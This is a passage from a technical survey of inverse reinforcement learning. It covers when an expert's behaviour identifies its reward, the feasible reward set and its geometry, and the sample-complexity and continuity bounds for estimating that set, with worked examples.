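V is the only unknown in this equation, which has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. The probabilities then give Q for every action, and subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q gives the reward.

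Kang calls the anchor a normalisation because it fixes the location of the reward without ruling out any pattern of choices. This is correct within one environment, but a wrong anchor can give wrong predictions when the environment changes. In the L/R example, suppose we set the reward to zero for R in s0 and for one action in each of sL and sR. The recovered reward is then 0.4 for L and zero everywhere else. It predicts that the expert will still take L 73% of the time when both actions lead to sL, but the true figure is 6%. The anchor action therefore needs a known payoff. In Rust's study of bus engines, a standard example in this literature, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and the model's specification includes the price of a new one.

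Another common assumption is that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show that such a reward exists only if some function v satisfies

λ [log π(a | s) − log π(a_0 | s)] = γ Σ_{s'} [p(s' | s, a) − p(s' | s, a_0)] v(s')

for every state and action, where a_0 is any fixed reference action. With many actions there are more equations than unknowns, so the assumption can fail visibly. When it holds, the reward is determined up to a constant under the same condition as with two discount factors: no function of the next state, apart from constants, may have an expected value that the agent's actions never change.

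In small problems, the check rules nothing out. A state-only reward fits the 73% in the L/R example exactly by making sL worth 0.4 more than sR. The true difference is 1.5, but the expert's immediate preference for R offsets the rest. In the second environment, the state-only reward predicts an even split between L and R.

Adversarial IRL, an algorithm by Fu, Luo and Levine, also relies on a state-only reward. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a learning agent, and gives each transition a score of the form g(s) + γh(s') − h(s), where g is meant to capture the reward and h the shaping. Kang shows that with deterministic transitions and fully successful training, the score equals log π(a | s), which can already be estimated from the expert's action frequencies. Separating it correctly into g and h requires a state-only reward, deterministic transitions,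 a sufficiently connected environment and training that reaches its exact end point. If any of these is missing, the shaping ambiguity returns.

Kim and colleagues assume instead that the reward stays the same from stage to stage and that the agent has a finite horizon. An agent near the end has little future left, so comparing its late choices with its early ones is rather like comparing choices under two discount factors. They call a problem weakly identifiable if behaviour determines the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a constant, and strongly identifiable if behaviour determines the reward of every state-action pair, up to a constant.

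Every deterministic problem with a fixed starting state is weakly identifiable under their model. The agent can choose its whole trajectory, and the probability of each trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the ratio of two trajectories' probabilities determines the difference between their total rewards. A problem with random transitions may not be weakly identifiable. Kim and colleagues describe an environment where the next state is uniformly random whatever the agent does, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot make that state more likely, so it acts at random, as it would if every state had the same reward.

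To get single rewards from the totals, we count the visits to each state. Cao and colleagues give an example with three states, in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. Suppose the reward depends only on the state, there is no discounting, and each trajectory covers seven states starting from A.

| Trajectory | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C B A C B A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
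| A B A C B A B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A B A B A B A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The second trajectory replaces one visit to C in the first with a visit to B, so the difference between their totals is the reward in B minus the reward in C. The third replaces the last visit to C with a visit to A, which gives the reward in A minus the reward in C. These two differences determine all three rewards up to an additive constant. If the route from A to C were closed, the agent could only alternate between A and B, so every trajectory would have the same counts and the agent's behaviour would reveal nothing about the rewards.

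Kim and colleagues represent this idea with a graph that has a vertex for every state-action pair, and ask whether the agent can reach all the vertices in the same number of steps. Cao and colleagues extend the analysis to random transitions, where the agent must also have enough distinct actions to produce sufficiently varied patterns of visits. An observer can check these conditions from a model of the environment before watching the agent act.

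### Continuous problems and finite data

The results so far assume finite sets of states and actions, but a robot arm's positions and movements are continuous. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, May 2026) extends the basic identification result to very general spaces, including continuous ones. In one fixed finite-horizon environment, the expert's behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes on sets of states and actions that the expert reaches with probability zero. These sets are the same for every entropy-regularised expert in that environment, whatever its reward. The theorem does not cover the use of a second environment.

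The paper's main subject is how many demonstrations a learner needs. The learner knows the environment and λ, and sees n independent trajectories. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and the learner estimates the weights θ by minimising

J*(θ) − θ · φ̂,

where J*(θ) is the best achievable return under θ, entropy bonus included, and φ̂ is the expert's average feature total. A further assumption is that every change in the weights changes behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour express this through the matrix of second derivatives of J*, which must have no flat direction. They show that the flat directions are exactly the weight changes that leave the expert's trajectories as they were.

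Under these assumptions, and once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights is at most of order

d_* log(1/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ, apart from a smaller term in 1/n². The effective dimension d_* equals λd when transitions are deterministic and the expert fits the model. A measure of how far the learned policy's trajectories are from the expert's, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, falls at the same rate towards the lowest value that the features allow. Earlier guarantees for comparable measures of error fell only as 1/√n. The authors also prove that no estimator can beat the order λd/n for the weights in the deterministic, well-specified case. The upper bound needs no minimum frequency of visits to every state, and it holds even when no choice of weights reproduces the expert, although θ then converges to the best-fitting weights and may not be the expert's own.

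"Fast" refers to squared error, so halving the error in the weights still takes four times as many trajectories. In the L/R example, the standard error of the estimated gap is λ/√(n p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of L. For a true gap of 0.4, this is about 0.03 with 1,000 trajectories and about 0.014 with 4,000.

The theorem also scales the error in each direction by that direction's effect on behaviour, so a combination of weights that barely affects the expert's choices can be far from its true value and still contribute little to the error. If the combination has no effect at all, the assumption fails. For example, if the learner has one feature for taking R and another for being in sL, data from the first environment determine only the difference between their weights, because the expert there enters sL exactly when it does not take R. Collecting trajectories more efficiently will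 not separate the two weights.

When transitions are random, maximising the likelihood of the expert's actions may use the data more efficiently than the method above, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can lead to a non-convex optimisation problem, which an algorithm may be unable to solve reliably. It is an open question whether any tractable method achieves the best possible accuracy in this case.

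### What the observer must already know

The strongest objection to this programme is that it moves the ambiguity into quantities the observer must already know. Cao and colleagues assume that λ, the discount factors and the transition probabilities are known. The observer can learn the transition probabilities by watching for long enough, since an expert who chooses randomly eventually tries everything it can reach. λ and the discount factors are harder to obtain.

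A wrong λ does limited damage if it is wrong by the same factor everywhere. An observer who assumes 0.8 when the truth is 0.4 doubles every difference in reward, which amounts to a change of units. The damage is worse if λ varies. Suppose the expert is less careful in the unfamiliar second environment, so that its λ there is 0.8. It then takes L about 20% of the time. An observer who still assumes 0.4 calculates a gap of −0.55 where the true one is −1.1, and concludes that sL is worth 0.95 more than sR, when the true difference is 1.5. (A later section takes up what happens when the whole behaviour model is wrong.)

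Mistaking the discount factor can cause even larger errors. Of the two experts above, one gives the second stage full weight and the other gives it half. If the observer believes the second expert's weight is 0.8, only a fifth of the later difference in reward is left to account for the 0.75 difference between the gaps. The observer then estimates the later difference as 3.75, when it is really 1.5. People's discount factors can't be observed directly, and two people who differ in patience may well also differ in what they want.

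Defenders of the approach can answer that such mistakes can sometimes be detected from the data. In the environment with 10 states and 5 actions, two policies give 50 equations for 20 unknowns, so if the policies come from agents with different rewards, the equations will usually have no solution. In the L/R example, two frequencies determine two differences, so a solution always exists. A third environment in which R leads to sL half the time would provide a test. The recovered reward implies that the expert will take L about 29% of the time there, and a very different frequency would show that one of the assumptions is false.

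Someone studying a mouse can rebuild the maze and run this test, but an economist with one company's maintenance records has to wait for prices or engines to change. In either case, the expert must know about the change. If it still believes that R leads to sR, it will keep taking L 73% of the time, and the observer will wrongly conclude that it likes L for its own sake and does not care where it ends up.

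One ambiguity remains however the environment is changed. Using an entropy bonus amounts to assuming that the expert chooses evenly among actions by default. Adamczyk and colleagues allow any default policy π_0 and penalise the agent for departing from it. They show that behaviour stays the same if the default changes from π_0 to π_1 and λ log [π_0(a | s)/π_1(a | s)] is added to the reward. The expert in the example may find R better than L by 1.1 at the first stage, or it may be indifferent between them at that stage and take R 94% of the time by habit. These two experts would behave identically wherever L and R led.

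## Returning every reward that explains the behaviour

An analyst who does not want to rely on a selection rule, or on a model of the expert's mistakes, can return every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) studied this collection, the feasible reward set, to find out how errors in the estimated environment and policy affect the recovered reward. The effect on any single recovered reward depends on the algorithm, since different algorithms choose different rewards from the same behaviour. Metelli and colleagues therefore treated an IRL algorithm as a choice function that picks one reward from a problem's feasible set, and analysed the set itself.

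If a robot trained on a recovered reward behaves badly, there may have been too little data, or the rule for choosing among the possible rewards may have picked an unsuitable one. Returning the whole set separates these two causes, because a guarantee for the set concerns only the data and holds whichever rule the user applies afterwards. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adopt the set because they want to collect data from which any IRL algorithm can recover a good reward.

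In their example, an expert recommends a path that leads to a carrot, although another path leads to treasure. The expert may like the carrot better, or may prefer the treasure but know that it is very hard to reach. If the learner explores and finds the treasure easy to reach, only the first explanation remains. If the treasure is hard to reach, both explanations stay in the set.

In the example with actions L and R, the feasible set contains both the true reward, under which L is immediately worse than R, and the widest-margin reward, under which L is immediately better. The set therefore shows that the expert's behaviour does not determine which action is immediately better.

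### From inequalities to a formula

Ng and Russell had already characterised the set in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their condition, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* restates, concerns discounted problems where the reward depends only on the state. Label the actions so that the expert always takes action 1, let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and write the rewards of all the states as a column R. The expert's values are then (I − γP_1)^(−1) R, where I is the identity matrix, and the expert is optimal exactly when

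(P_1 − P_a)(I − γP_1)^(−1) R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Each row compares the states that action 1 and action a lead to, using the expert's value function. With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) linear inequalities.

For rewards that may depend on the action and the stage as well, Metelli and colleagues defined the set in 2023 by a condition on the expert's advantage. A reward is feasible if

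A_h^{π^E}(s, a) ≤ 0 for every state s, action a and stage h.

If some action had a positive advantage, the expert could raise its return from that state by switching to it. The condition also implies that every action the expert plays has an advantage of zero. V is the average of the Q-values of the expert's actions, weighted by how often it plays them, so the weighted average of their advantages is zero. Since no advantage is positive, a negative advantage for any action the expert plays would make that average negative.

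These conditions are implicit, meaning that they let us test a reward but do not tell us how to construct one. The explicit form does. Take a feasible reward and let V be the expert's value function. The Bellman equation says that r_h(s, a) equals Q_h(s, a) minus the expected value of the next state, and Q_h(s, a) is V_h(s) plus the advantage. Write A_h(s, a), without the superscript, for the amount that the expert would lose by taking an action it never plays. Then

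r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}(s') if the expert sometimes plays a,

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} p_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}(s') − A_h(s, a) if it never does.

Conversely, the formula gives a feasible reward for any numbers V_h(s), with V_{H+1} = 0, and any nonnegative penalties A_h(s, a). At the last stage, every action the expert plays earns V_H(s), so V_H is the expert's value function there. If V_{h+1} is the expert's value function at stage h+1, the formula gives Q_h(s, a) = V_h(s) for the actions the expert plays and V_h(s) − A_h(s, a) for the others. The expert's value at stage h is therefore V_h(s), and no action has a positive advantage. By induction back to stage 1, the expert is optimal, so the formula produces all the feasible rewards and no others.

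Metelli and colleagues proved the discounted version in 2021, and Lindner and colleagues extended it to a finite horizon. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the expected value. The derivation requires a minus, which is what Metelli and colleagues have in 2023.)

The terms in V are the potential shaping from the first section, with the sign of the potential reversed. They depend on the environment but not on the expert, and behaviour does not restrict them. The penalties depend on the expert only through which actions it never plays. They can take any non-negative value, which is the ambiguity about rejected options from the first section.

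The true reward in the L/R example has V_1(s0) = 0.5, V_2(sL) = 1, V_2(sR) = −0.5 and A = 0.4 for R. The formula gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 for L and 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6 for R. At the second stage no later value remains to subtract, so the rewards are 1 in sL and −0.5 in sR. The other rewards from the first section's table have these coordinates:

| Reward | V_1(s0) | V_2(sL) | V_2(sR) | A for R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
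| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Constant (zero) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halved | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.2 |
| Shaped | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Unchosen option changed | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |

Any other row of numbers would also describe a feasible reward, provided the last one is not negative.

### The shape of the set

For a fixed policy, the advantages are linear in the reward. Multiplying a feasible reward by a positive number multiplies its advantages by that number, and adding two feasible rewards adds their advantages, so neither operation can make an advantage positive. If rewards are unbounded, the feasible set is therefore a convex cone, which contains every positive multiple of each member and every average of two members. For example, averaging the true reward with the shaped one gives 0 for L, 0.35 for R, 0.5 in sL and −0.25 in sR. This average also explains the behaviour, because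 L is still better than R by 0.4.

The cone also contains whole lines through zero. If all the penalties are zero, no action is better than any other, and this remains true when the sign of every reward is reversed. In the example, the reward that gives −1 for L, 1 in sL and nothing elsewhere makes both totals zero, and so does its negative. Adding any multiple of this reward to a feasible reward keeps the expert optimal. If rewards are unbounded, the feasible set in the example is half of four-dimensional space. Its boundary consists of the rewards under which L and R tie, and A increases with distance from it.

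Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 restricts the cone to the part inside a box. The values then satisfy |V_h(s)| ≤ H − h + 1, because each remaining stage contributes at most 1 in absolute value. Metelli and colleagues state the same limit for the penalties, but the correct limit is twice as large when rewards can be negative. In the two-stage example, the widest-margin reward gives L a total of 2 and R a total of −2, so the penalty is 4.

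Inside the box, the values and penalties can no longer vary independently. A penalty of 4 is possible only if all four rewards are at their extremes. But the box still allows small rewards, and zero is always in the set.

### Frequencies and slips

An exactly optimal expert plays an action only if no other action is better. Whether the expert plays it 1% or 99% of the time, the action must be among the best. In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues therefore compare two experts by which actions each plays and ignore the probabilities.

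An expert who plays both L and R must therefore be indifferent between them. The condition on the four rewards changes from an inequality to an equation,

r_1(s0, L) + r_2(sL) = r_1(s0, R) + r_2(sR),

and the set shrinks from half the space to its boundary. Under exact optimality, indifference thus reveals more about the reward than a consistent choice does. Every additional action that the expert plays in a state fixes one more penalty at zero.

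This makes the set sensitive to slips. Suppose the expert has the true reward and always intends to play L, but plays R by accident once in a thousand trajectories. An analyst who assumes every recorded action was intended will conclude that the two actions tie, and will exclude the true reward, under which they differ by 0.4. The opposite mistake is less serious. If the expert really does play both actions but the data show only one, the analyst fixes too few penalties and gets a set that is too large but still contains the true reward. The 2021 error analysis has the same asymmetry. When the environment is known exactly, identifying one of the expert's actions in each state ensures that the estimated set contains every feasible reward, but the analyst has to identify all of them to exclude every infeasible one.

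### Zero belongs to every set

The zero reward is feasible for every policy in every environment, so the set always allows that the expert wants nothing. A critic can fairly ask what anyone learns from such a set. Ng and Russell called the abundance of solutions degeneracy and tried to remove it with their margin rule.

The set rules out some hypotheses about the expert's goal. To test a hypothesis, we compute the expert's advantages under the corresponding reward, working back from the last stage, and check that none is positive. In the example, if the expert only wanted to reach sR, the reward would be 1 there and 0 elsewhere. R would then total 1 and L would total 0, so the expert's choice of L refutes this hypothesis. The hypothesis that the expert only wants to reach sL passes. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, exactly half of the possible reward functions, by volume, fail the test, because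 swapping the rewards of L and sL with those of R and sR turns each reward function under which L totals more into one under which R does.

Half is not much, and most of what we would like to know is still open. Each of the four rewards taken separately can be positive or negative. A second observation helps a good deal. Suppose we watch the same exactly optimal expert in the environment where both actions lead to sL, and it plays R. Its reward must now also satisfy r_1(s0, R) ≥ r_1(s0, L). Let x be the immediate advantage of R over L, and let y be the advantage of sL over sR. The two observations together require

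0 ≤ x ≤ y.

Both x and y are positive in a quarter of the box, and y is larger than x in half of that quarter, so an eighth of the box remains. Under every remaining reward, R is at least as good as L immediately and sL is at least as good as sR, so we can conclude both without choosing a reward.

The zero reward stays in the set however many environments are added, because it satisfies every condition they impose. An analyst who is confident that the expert has a goal can require every unplayed action to have a strictly negative advantage. According to the 2021 paper, which credits the result to Ng and Russell, the expert's policy is then the only optimal one, which rules out zero. But this still allows the true reward scaled down to a thousandth of its size, and requiring a fixed minimum margin causes the sudden jumps described earlier.

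*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) shows that observing less skilled agents alongside an optimal expert can significantly shrink the set of rewards that explain the behaviour. In the example, if a novice with the same reward plays R, and we know that it loses at most 0.5 by doing so, then the penalty on R is at most 0.5, which rules out the last reward in the table. Lazzati and colleagues also allow a known lower limit on the loss. If the novice loses at least 0.1, the zero reward is ruled out too, since no agent can lose anything under it.

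Users who need a single reward to train a machine still have to choose it carefully from the estimated set. Metelli and colleagues compared four ways of choosing on 200 randomly generated problems: a random pick from the feasible rewards, the widest gap, Abbeel and Ng's linear method, and maximum entropy. Random choice improved with more data, but it converged more slowly than the other three, and its error did not readily get close to zero. Metelli and colleagues think this is because a random reward often separates good actions from bad ones only weakly.

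A user who knows what the reward is for can take that into account when choosing a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that, depending on the application, some reward performs better than an arbitrary member of the feasible set, and that this reward need not belong to the set. This supports postponing the choice, because a selection rule built into the inference cannot suit every later use. A reward can also be useful for a task without being a possible account of what the expert wants.

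### What each assumption removes

The feasible set includes every reward that fits, without favouring any of them, but it assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. Entropy-regularised choice replaces that assumption with a specific model of the expert's mistakes. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) compares how much each assumption leaves undetermined about the reward. In a discounted problem with n states and k actions, the feasible set has n dimensions under entropy-regularised choice. Under exact optimality, it has nk dimensions when the expert plays a single action in each state.

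The same work gives an explicit form for a related behaviour model called Boltzmann rationality, which also leaves n dimensions. A Boltzmann-rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/λ), where Q* is the Q-function of the best policy. Such an expert's values take no account of the mistakes it will make later. The most frequent action in each state is the best one, and the penalty on any other action is

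A(s, a) = λ log [max_{a'} π(a' | s) / π(a | s)].

An expert who takes L 73% of the time with λ = 0.4 therefore has a penalty of 0.4 × log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.4, on R. The values V remain free, as before. The rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational expert are thus a slice of the feasible set for a policy that always plays the most frequent action. If we assume a known pattern of mistakes instead of exact optimality, we learn the size of each penalty and not only its sign.

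The table shows what this means for a problem with 10 states and 5 actions.

| Assumption or evidence | What stays open | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality, one action played in each state | All values and 40 penalties | 50 |
| Exact optimality, every action played in every state | All values | 10 |
| Entropy-regularised choice, λ known | All values | 10 |
| The same, with a value-distinguishing second environment | One constant | 1 |

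The second and third rows have the same number of dimensions and could describe the same record of behaviour, but they lead to different conclusions. Under exact optimality, an expert who mixes its actions is indifferent among them, so every reward allowed makes all policies equally good. Under entropy-regularised choice, the rarer actions are worse. No reward satisfies both accounts unless the expert chooses evenly among its actions in every state, because that is how an indifferent agent with an entropy bonus would act. Exact optimality is therefore not the more cautious assumption for an expert that mixes its actions. Both assumptions remove 40 dimensions, and exact optimality also removes the true reward if the rare actions were mistakes.

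Someone with all the prior knowledge the last row requires has little reason to return a large set. But a biologist who has watched an animal take the same path every day, and has no theory of its errors, has no frequencies from which to calculate penalties. The feasible set is the better answer for that biologist, even though it narrows down the reward less.

The true reward belongs to the set only if the expert maximises its expected return. Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek (2024), in *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory*, describe a captain who receives a reward of 10 for reaching port A, 5 for port B and 1 for port C, and a penalty of 100 for entering shark-infested water. The direct route to A runs close to the sharks. The captain is under heavy mental strain and expects to make steering mistakes, so he heads for B along a route that leaves room for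 error. The sea is deterministic and another captain could follow the route to A perfectly, so that route is the unique optimal policy under the true reward. The captain's trip to B therefore excludes the true reward from the set, even with unlimited data. Çelikok and colleagues still return every compatible reward, but they let the reward depend on how often the agent visits each state and action, and they require the observed behaviour to be an equilibrium of a game instead of an optimal policy.

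## How much data the feasible set needs

A learner working from samples can only compute the feasible set for its estimates of the environment and the expert's policy, which may differ from the true feasible set. Metelli and colleagues (2023) worked out when the two sets are close and how many samples that takes. They assumed the learner has a generative model, which lets it query the environment and the expert in any state.

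### The distance between two sets

Metelli and colleagues compare the true set R with the estimated set R̂ by the Hausdorff distance,

max { sup_{r ∈ R} inf_{r̂ ∈ R̂} d(r, r̂), sup_{r̂ ∈ R̂} inf_{r ∈ R} d(r, r̂) },

where d(r, r̂) is the largest difference between two rewards at any state, action and stage. The first term is the distance from the estimated set to the feasible reward farthest from it, and the second swaps the two sets.

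Either term alone would be easy to satisfy without any data. A method that returned only the zero reward would get a perfect score on the second term, because zero is feasible for every expert. A method that returned every reward between −1 and 1 would get a perfect score on the first. In the example with actions L and R, both useless answers have a Hausdorff distance of 1 from the true set. Lindner and colleagues set a similar pair of conditions and compare them to recall and precision.

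Two feasible sets are never more than 1 apart, because both contain zero and no reward is more than 1 away from it.

Earlier guarantees were weaker. According to Metelli and colleagues, those in Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) and Lindner and colleagues (2022) fix one reference reward in each set and require only that the other set contain a reward close to it. Lindner and colleagues state their criterion for each reward in the set, but both analyses bound the error for one value function at a time. The Hausdorff distance requires every reward to have a close counterpart at once, including the reward most affected by the errors in the particular sample.

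For example, suppose an action leads to each of ten states with equal probability and the learner samples it 1,000 times. If the value function is fixed in advance, with 1 for five of the states and −1 for the other five, the learner's estimate of the expected next value will be off by about 0.025 on average. The average error rises to about 0.076 if the value function is chosen after seeing the sample, with 1 for every state that came up more often than expected and −1 for the others. With S states, the second error is roughly √S times the first. Since errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples, reducing the second error to the size of the first takes about S times as much data.

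The earlier rates accordingly grow only in proportion to S. For discounted problems with a generative model, the 2021 paper needs a number of samples of order

γ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

ignoring logarithms, where A is the number of actions and ε is the permitted error in the Q-function. Lindner and colleagues get H⁵SA/ε² for a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of the horizon, so this is one factor of H worse, and they attribute the extra factor to rewards that may change from stage to stage.

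The AceIRL algorithm achieves the same worst-case order of sample complexity without a generative model. In each round, it computes an exploration policy aimed at the parts of the environment where the reward is most uncertain, follows that policy for a number of episodes, and updates its estimates.

### Why small errors stay small

Metelli and colleagues' first result says that nearly equal problems have nearly equal feasible sets. To measure how different two problems are, they take the largest value over all states, actions and stages of

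(H − h + 1) [ m_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} |p_h(s' | s, a) − p̂_h(s' | s, a)| ]

and call it ρ. Here m_h(s, a) is 1 if only one of the two experts ever plays action a there, and 0 otherwise. The factor H − h + 1 is the number of stages left, since a mistake about where an action leads affects all the rewards that follow. The theorem states that the Hausdorff distance between the two feasible sets is at most

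2ρ / (1 + ρ).

The proof uses the explicit form of the set, in which values V and penalties A describe each feasible reward. Suppose the learner knows which actions the expert plays and has made errors only in the transitions. Keeping the V and A of any truly feasible reward and putting the estimated transitions into the formula gives a new reward that makes the expert optimal in the estimated environment. Each entry changes by at most ρ, so some entries may fall outside the range from −1 to 1, but none exceeds 1 + ρ in absolute value. Dividing every entry by 1 + ρ brings the reward back into range without changing which policy is best. Together, the two steps move each entry by at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The same argument works in the other direction, from rewards feasible in the estimated environment to truly feasible ones.

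A mistake about which actions the expert plays is another matter. It makes ρ at least 1, so the bound is at least 1 and tells us nothing. (The theorem therefore survives the paper's mistaken limit on the penalties, which matter only when the bound is already trivial.)

In the L/R example, suppose the learner estimates that R leads to sL 5% of the time, when it always leads to sR. The two distributions differ by 0.1 in total, two stages remain, and ρ is 0.2. The theorem guarantees a distance of at most 0.33, and the actual distance is 0.05. The worst case is the reward with −1 for L, 1 for R, 1 in sL and −1 in sR. Under this reward, L and R tie in the true environment, but R is better by 0.1 in the estimated environment. Raising the reward of L by 0.05 and lowering that of R by 0.05 restores the tie.

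### Restrictions that break continuity

That repair is possible only if the immediate reward of each action can be adjusted separately. Many IRL methods restrict the reward in ways that seem natural, and Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which a restriction removes the guarantee.

The commonest restriction is that the reward depends only on the state. Return to the version of the example in which R leads to sL or sR with equal probability and L leads to sL with probability 0.5 + η. Both actions start in s0, so under a state-only reward they earn the same amount immediately, and L is optimal exactly when

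η [r_2(sL) − r_2(sR)] ≥ 0.

If the true η is 0.01, the reward in sL must be at least as high as the reward in sR. If the learner estimates η as −0.01, the inequality reverses. The reward with 1 in sL and −1 in sR belongs to the true set, and the closest member of the estimated set has 0 in both states, so the sets are 1 apart. They stay 1 apart however small the two values of η are, as long as their signs differ. Without the restriction, the distance for η = ±0.01 is about 0.02.

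Requiring the reward to be the same at every stage causes a similar jump. In Metelli and colleagues' example, the agent starts in s0 and acts twice. Action a keeps it in s0 with probability 0.5 and action b with probability 0.5 + η; otherwise it moves to s1. The expert plays b, then a. Its last choice shows that a earns at least as much as b in s0. If η is positive, b is more likely than a to keep the agent in s0, so playing b first makes sense only if a in s0 earns at least as much as the agent gets in s1. A learner that gets the sign of η wrong reaches the opposite conclusion about s0 and s1.

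Metelli and colleagues take a reward close to 1 for both actions in s0 and 0.5 in s1. The nearest reward that fits the estimate gives about 0.75 everywhere, so the sets are at least 0.25 apart. The true gap is larger, because a reward of exactly 1 for both actions in s0 and −1 in s1 also explains the expert, and no reward in the estimated set is closer to it than the zero reward, which is at a distance of 1.

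The third restriction is the minimum margin over unplayed actions. (The paper's printed definition also admits ties, but its example rules them out.) Suppose the expert's action leads to a good state with probability 0.51 and the alternative does so with probability 0.5. The agent then stays in whichever state it reaches for 100 stages. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible margin is 2 from the immediate rewards plus 100 × 0.02 from the later ones, or 4, so a required margin of 4 is just achievable. If the learner estimates 0.5 instead of 0.51, the later rewards add nothing to the margin, no reward gives a margin above 2, and the estimated set is empty.

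More data does not always solve these problems. If η is exactly zero in the state-only example, L and R have the same consequences and every state-only reward is feasible. An estimate of η will rarely be exactly zero, and any other value excludes half of the rewards, so the estimated set usually remains at distance 1 from the true one. A better method would not solve this, because no finite number of samples can reliably distinguish η = 0 from every tiny positive η, and no single estimate can be less than 0.5 from both feasible sets. Even a simplifying assumption such as state-only rewards can therefore make a learnable feasible set unlearnable.

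As with the widest-margin rule, such an error hardly affects imitation. For η = 0.01, an agent trained in the true environment on the wrong state-only reward loses at most 0.02 of return.

### What counts as accurate enough

An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, on every IRL problem, the Hausdorff distance between its estimated set and the true one is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Its sample complexity is the number of queries it makes before it stops.

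The requirement also explains the earlier bound on a trained policy's loss, a constant times Hε. If two rewards differ by at most ε at every stage, any policy's returns under them differ by at most Hε. The optimal Q-functions therefore also differ by at most Hε. If we train a policy on the estimated reward in the true environment, that reward may overstate the policy's return by up to Hε and understate the best policy's return by up to Hε, so the trained policy loses at most 2Hε under the true reward.

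For H = 12 and ε = 0.1, that is a loss of up to 2.4, where returns range from −12 to 12. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, the learner would need an accuracy of 0.1/24 in the rewards, which takes about 576 times as many samples. Metelli and colleagues left open whether a learner who cares only about performance would need fewer samples.

### Problems on which every algorithm is slow

For any algorithm that meets the requirement, Metelli and colleagues state that there is a problem on which it needs at least

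(1/1024) (H³SA/ε²) (½ log(1/δ) + S/5)

samples on average. The learner already knows the expert's policy here, so it needs all of these samples to learn the transitions. If the transitions are the same at every stage, the learner can pool data across stages, and H³/1024 becomes H²/512.

The two terms in the last bracket come from two families of hard problems. The one behind log(1/δ) hides a slightly biased action.

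An agent waits for a random time, then arrives in one of many decision states. Whatever it does there, it moves to s+ or s− with equal probability and stays until the end. The expert always plays action a0. In some versions of the problem, one action a* instead leads to s+ with probability 0.5 + b when taken in one decision state at one stage h.

If the exception exists and the reward is −1 per stage in s+ and 1 per stage in s−, taking a* lowers the expected later reward by 2b(H − h), so the expert is right to play a0 even if a0 earns that much less immediately. Without the exception, a0 must earn at least as much immediately as a*. Making the first reward meet this condition means moving the immediate rewards of a0 and a* towards each other by b(H − h) each, so the feasible sets with and without the exception are at least b(H − h) apart. If b(H − h) = 2ε, no estimated set can be within less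 than ε of both, so the learner has to find out which version it faces.

Detecting a bias of b takes on the order of log(1/δ)/b² samples. Since b is proportional to ε/H, this is on the order of H² log(1/δ)/ε². The exception could be in any of roughly SAH combinations of state, action and stage, and the learner has to check them all, which raises the factor multiplying log(1/δ)/ε² from H² to H³SA.

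The S in the bracket comes from a problem with many possible next states. Action a0 leads to all of them with equal probability. Every other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less likely, and the learner has to find out which half is which. This matters because the pattern affects which rewards make the expert optimal. If the states that a* favours earn −1 and the rest earn 1, a* has a lower expected future reward than a0, so a0 can again earn less immediately and still be optimal. Under a sufficiently different pattern, the same reward would not make the expert optimal.

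The number of sufficiently different patterns grows exponentially with the number of next states, S. Fano's inequality implies that identifying one of M possibilities takes data proportional to log M, so the learner needs a number of samples proportional to S for each combination of state, action and stage. The total is of order H³S²A/ε². The learner needs this many samples because it must cover all rewards at once, and for any pattern it might miss, the feasible set contains a reward that depends on that pattern.

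In a problem with 100 states, the S term contributes 20 to the bracket, while a confidence of 99% adds only 2.3. The amount of data needed in large problems therefore depends much more on the number of states than on the confidence level.

Metelli and colleagues compare their bound to results on reward-free exploration, where a learner explores an environment before it is given a reward to maximise. RF-Express, an algorithm for that task, needs a number of samples of the same order, H³SA/ε² times (log(1/δ) + S). The similarity makes sense, because both learners have to estimate the transitions accurately enough for any reward.

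### Sampling everything equally

The algorithm that achieves this order is very simple. Uniform-sampling IRL takes one sample from every state, action and stage, updates its estimates and repeats. It stops once

2√2 (H − h + 1) √(c(n)/n) ≤ ε, where c(n) = log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1) log(e(1 + n/(S − 1))),

holds for every state, action and stage, with n the number of samples taken there so far. It then returns the feasible set of the estimated problem. (The paper prints the rule with an additional 2 under the root, which would roughly double the data, but the proof works without it.)

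The rule combines three facts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and the true distribution of next states is at most c(n)/n, everywhere and throughout the run. By Pinsker's inequality, the total difference between two distributions is at most the square root of twice their divergence. The continuity theorem then turns this difference into a bound on the Hausdorff distance.

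Solving for n shows that the algorithm stops after at most

(8H³SA/ε²) [log(SAH/δ) + (S − 1)C]

samples, where

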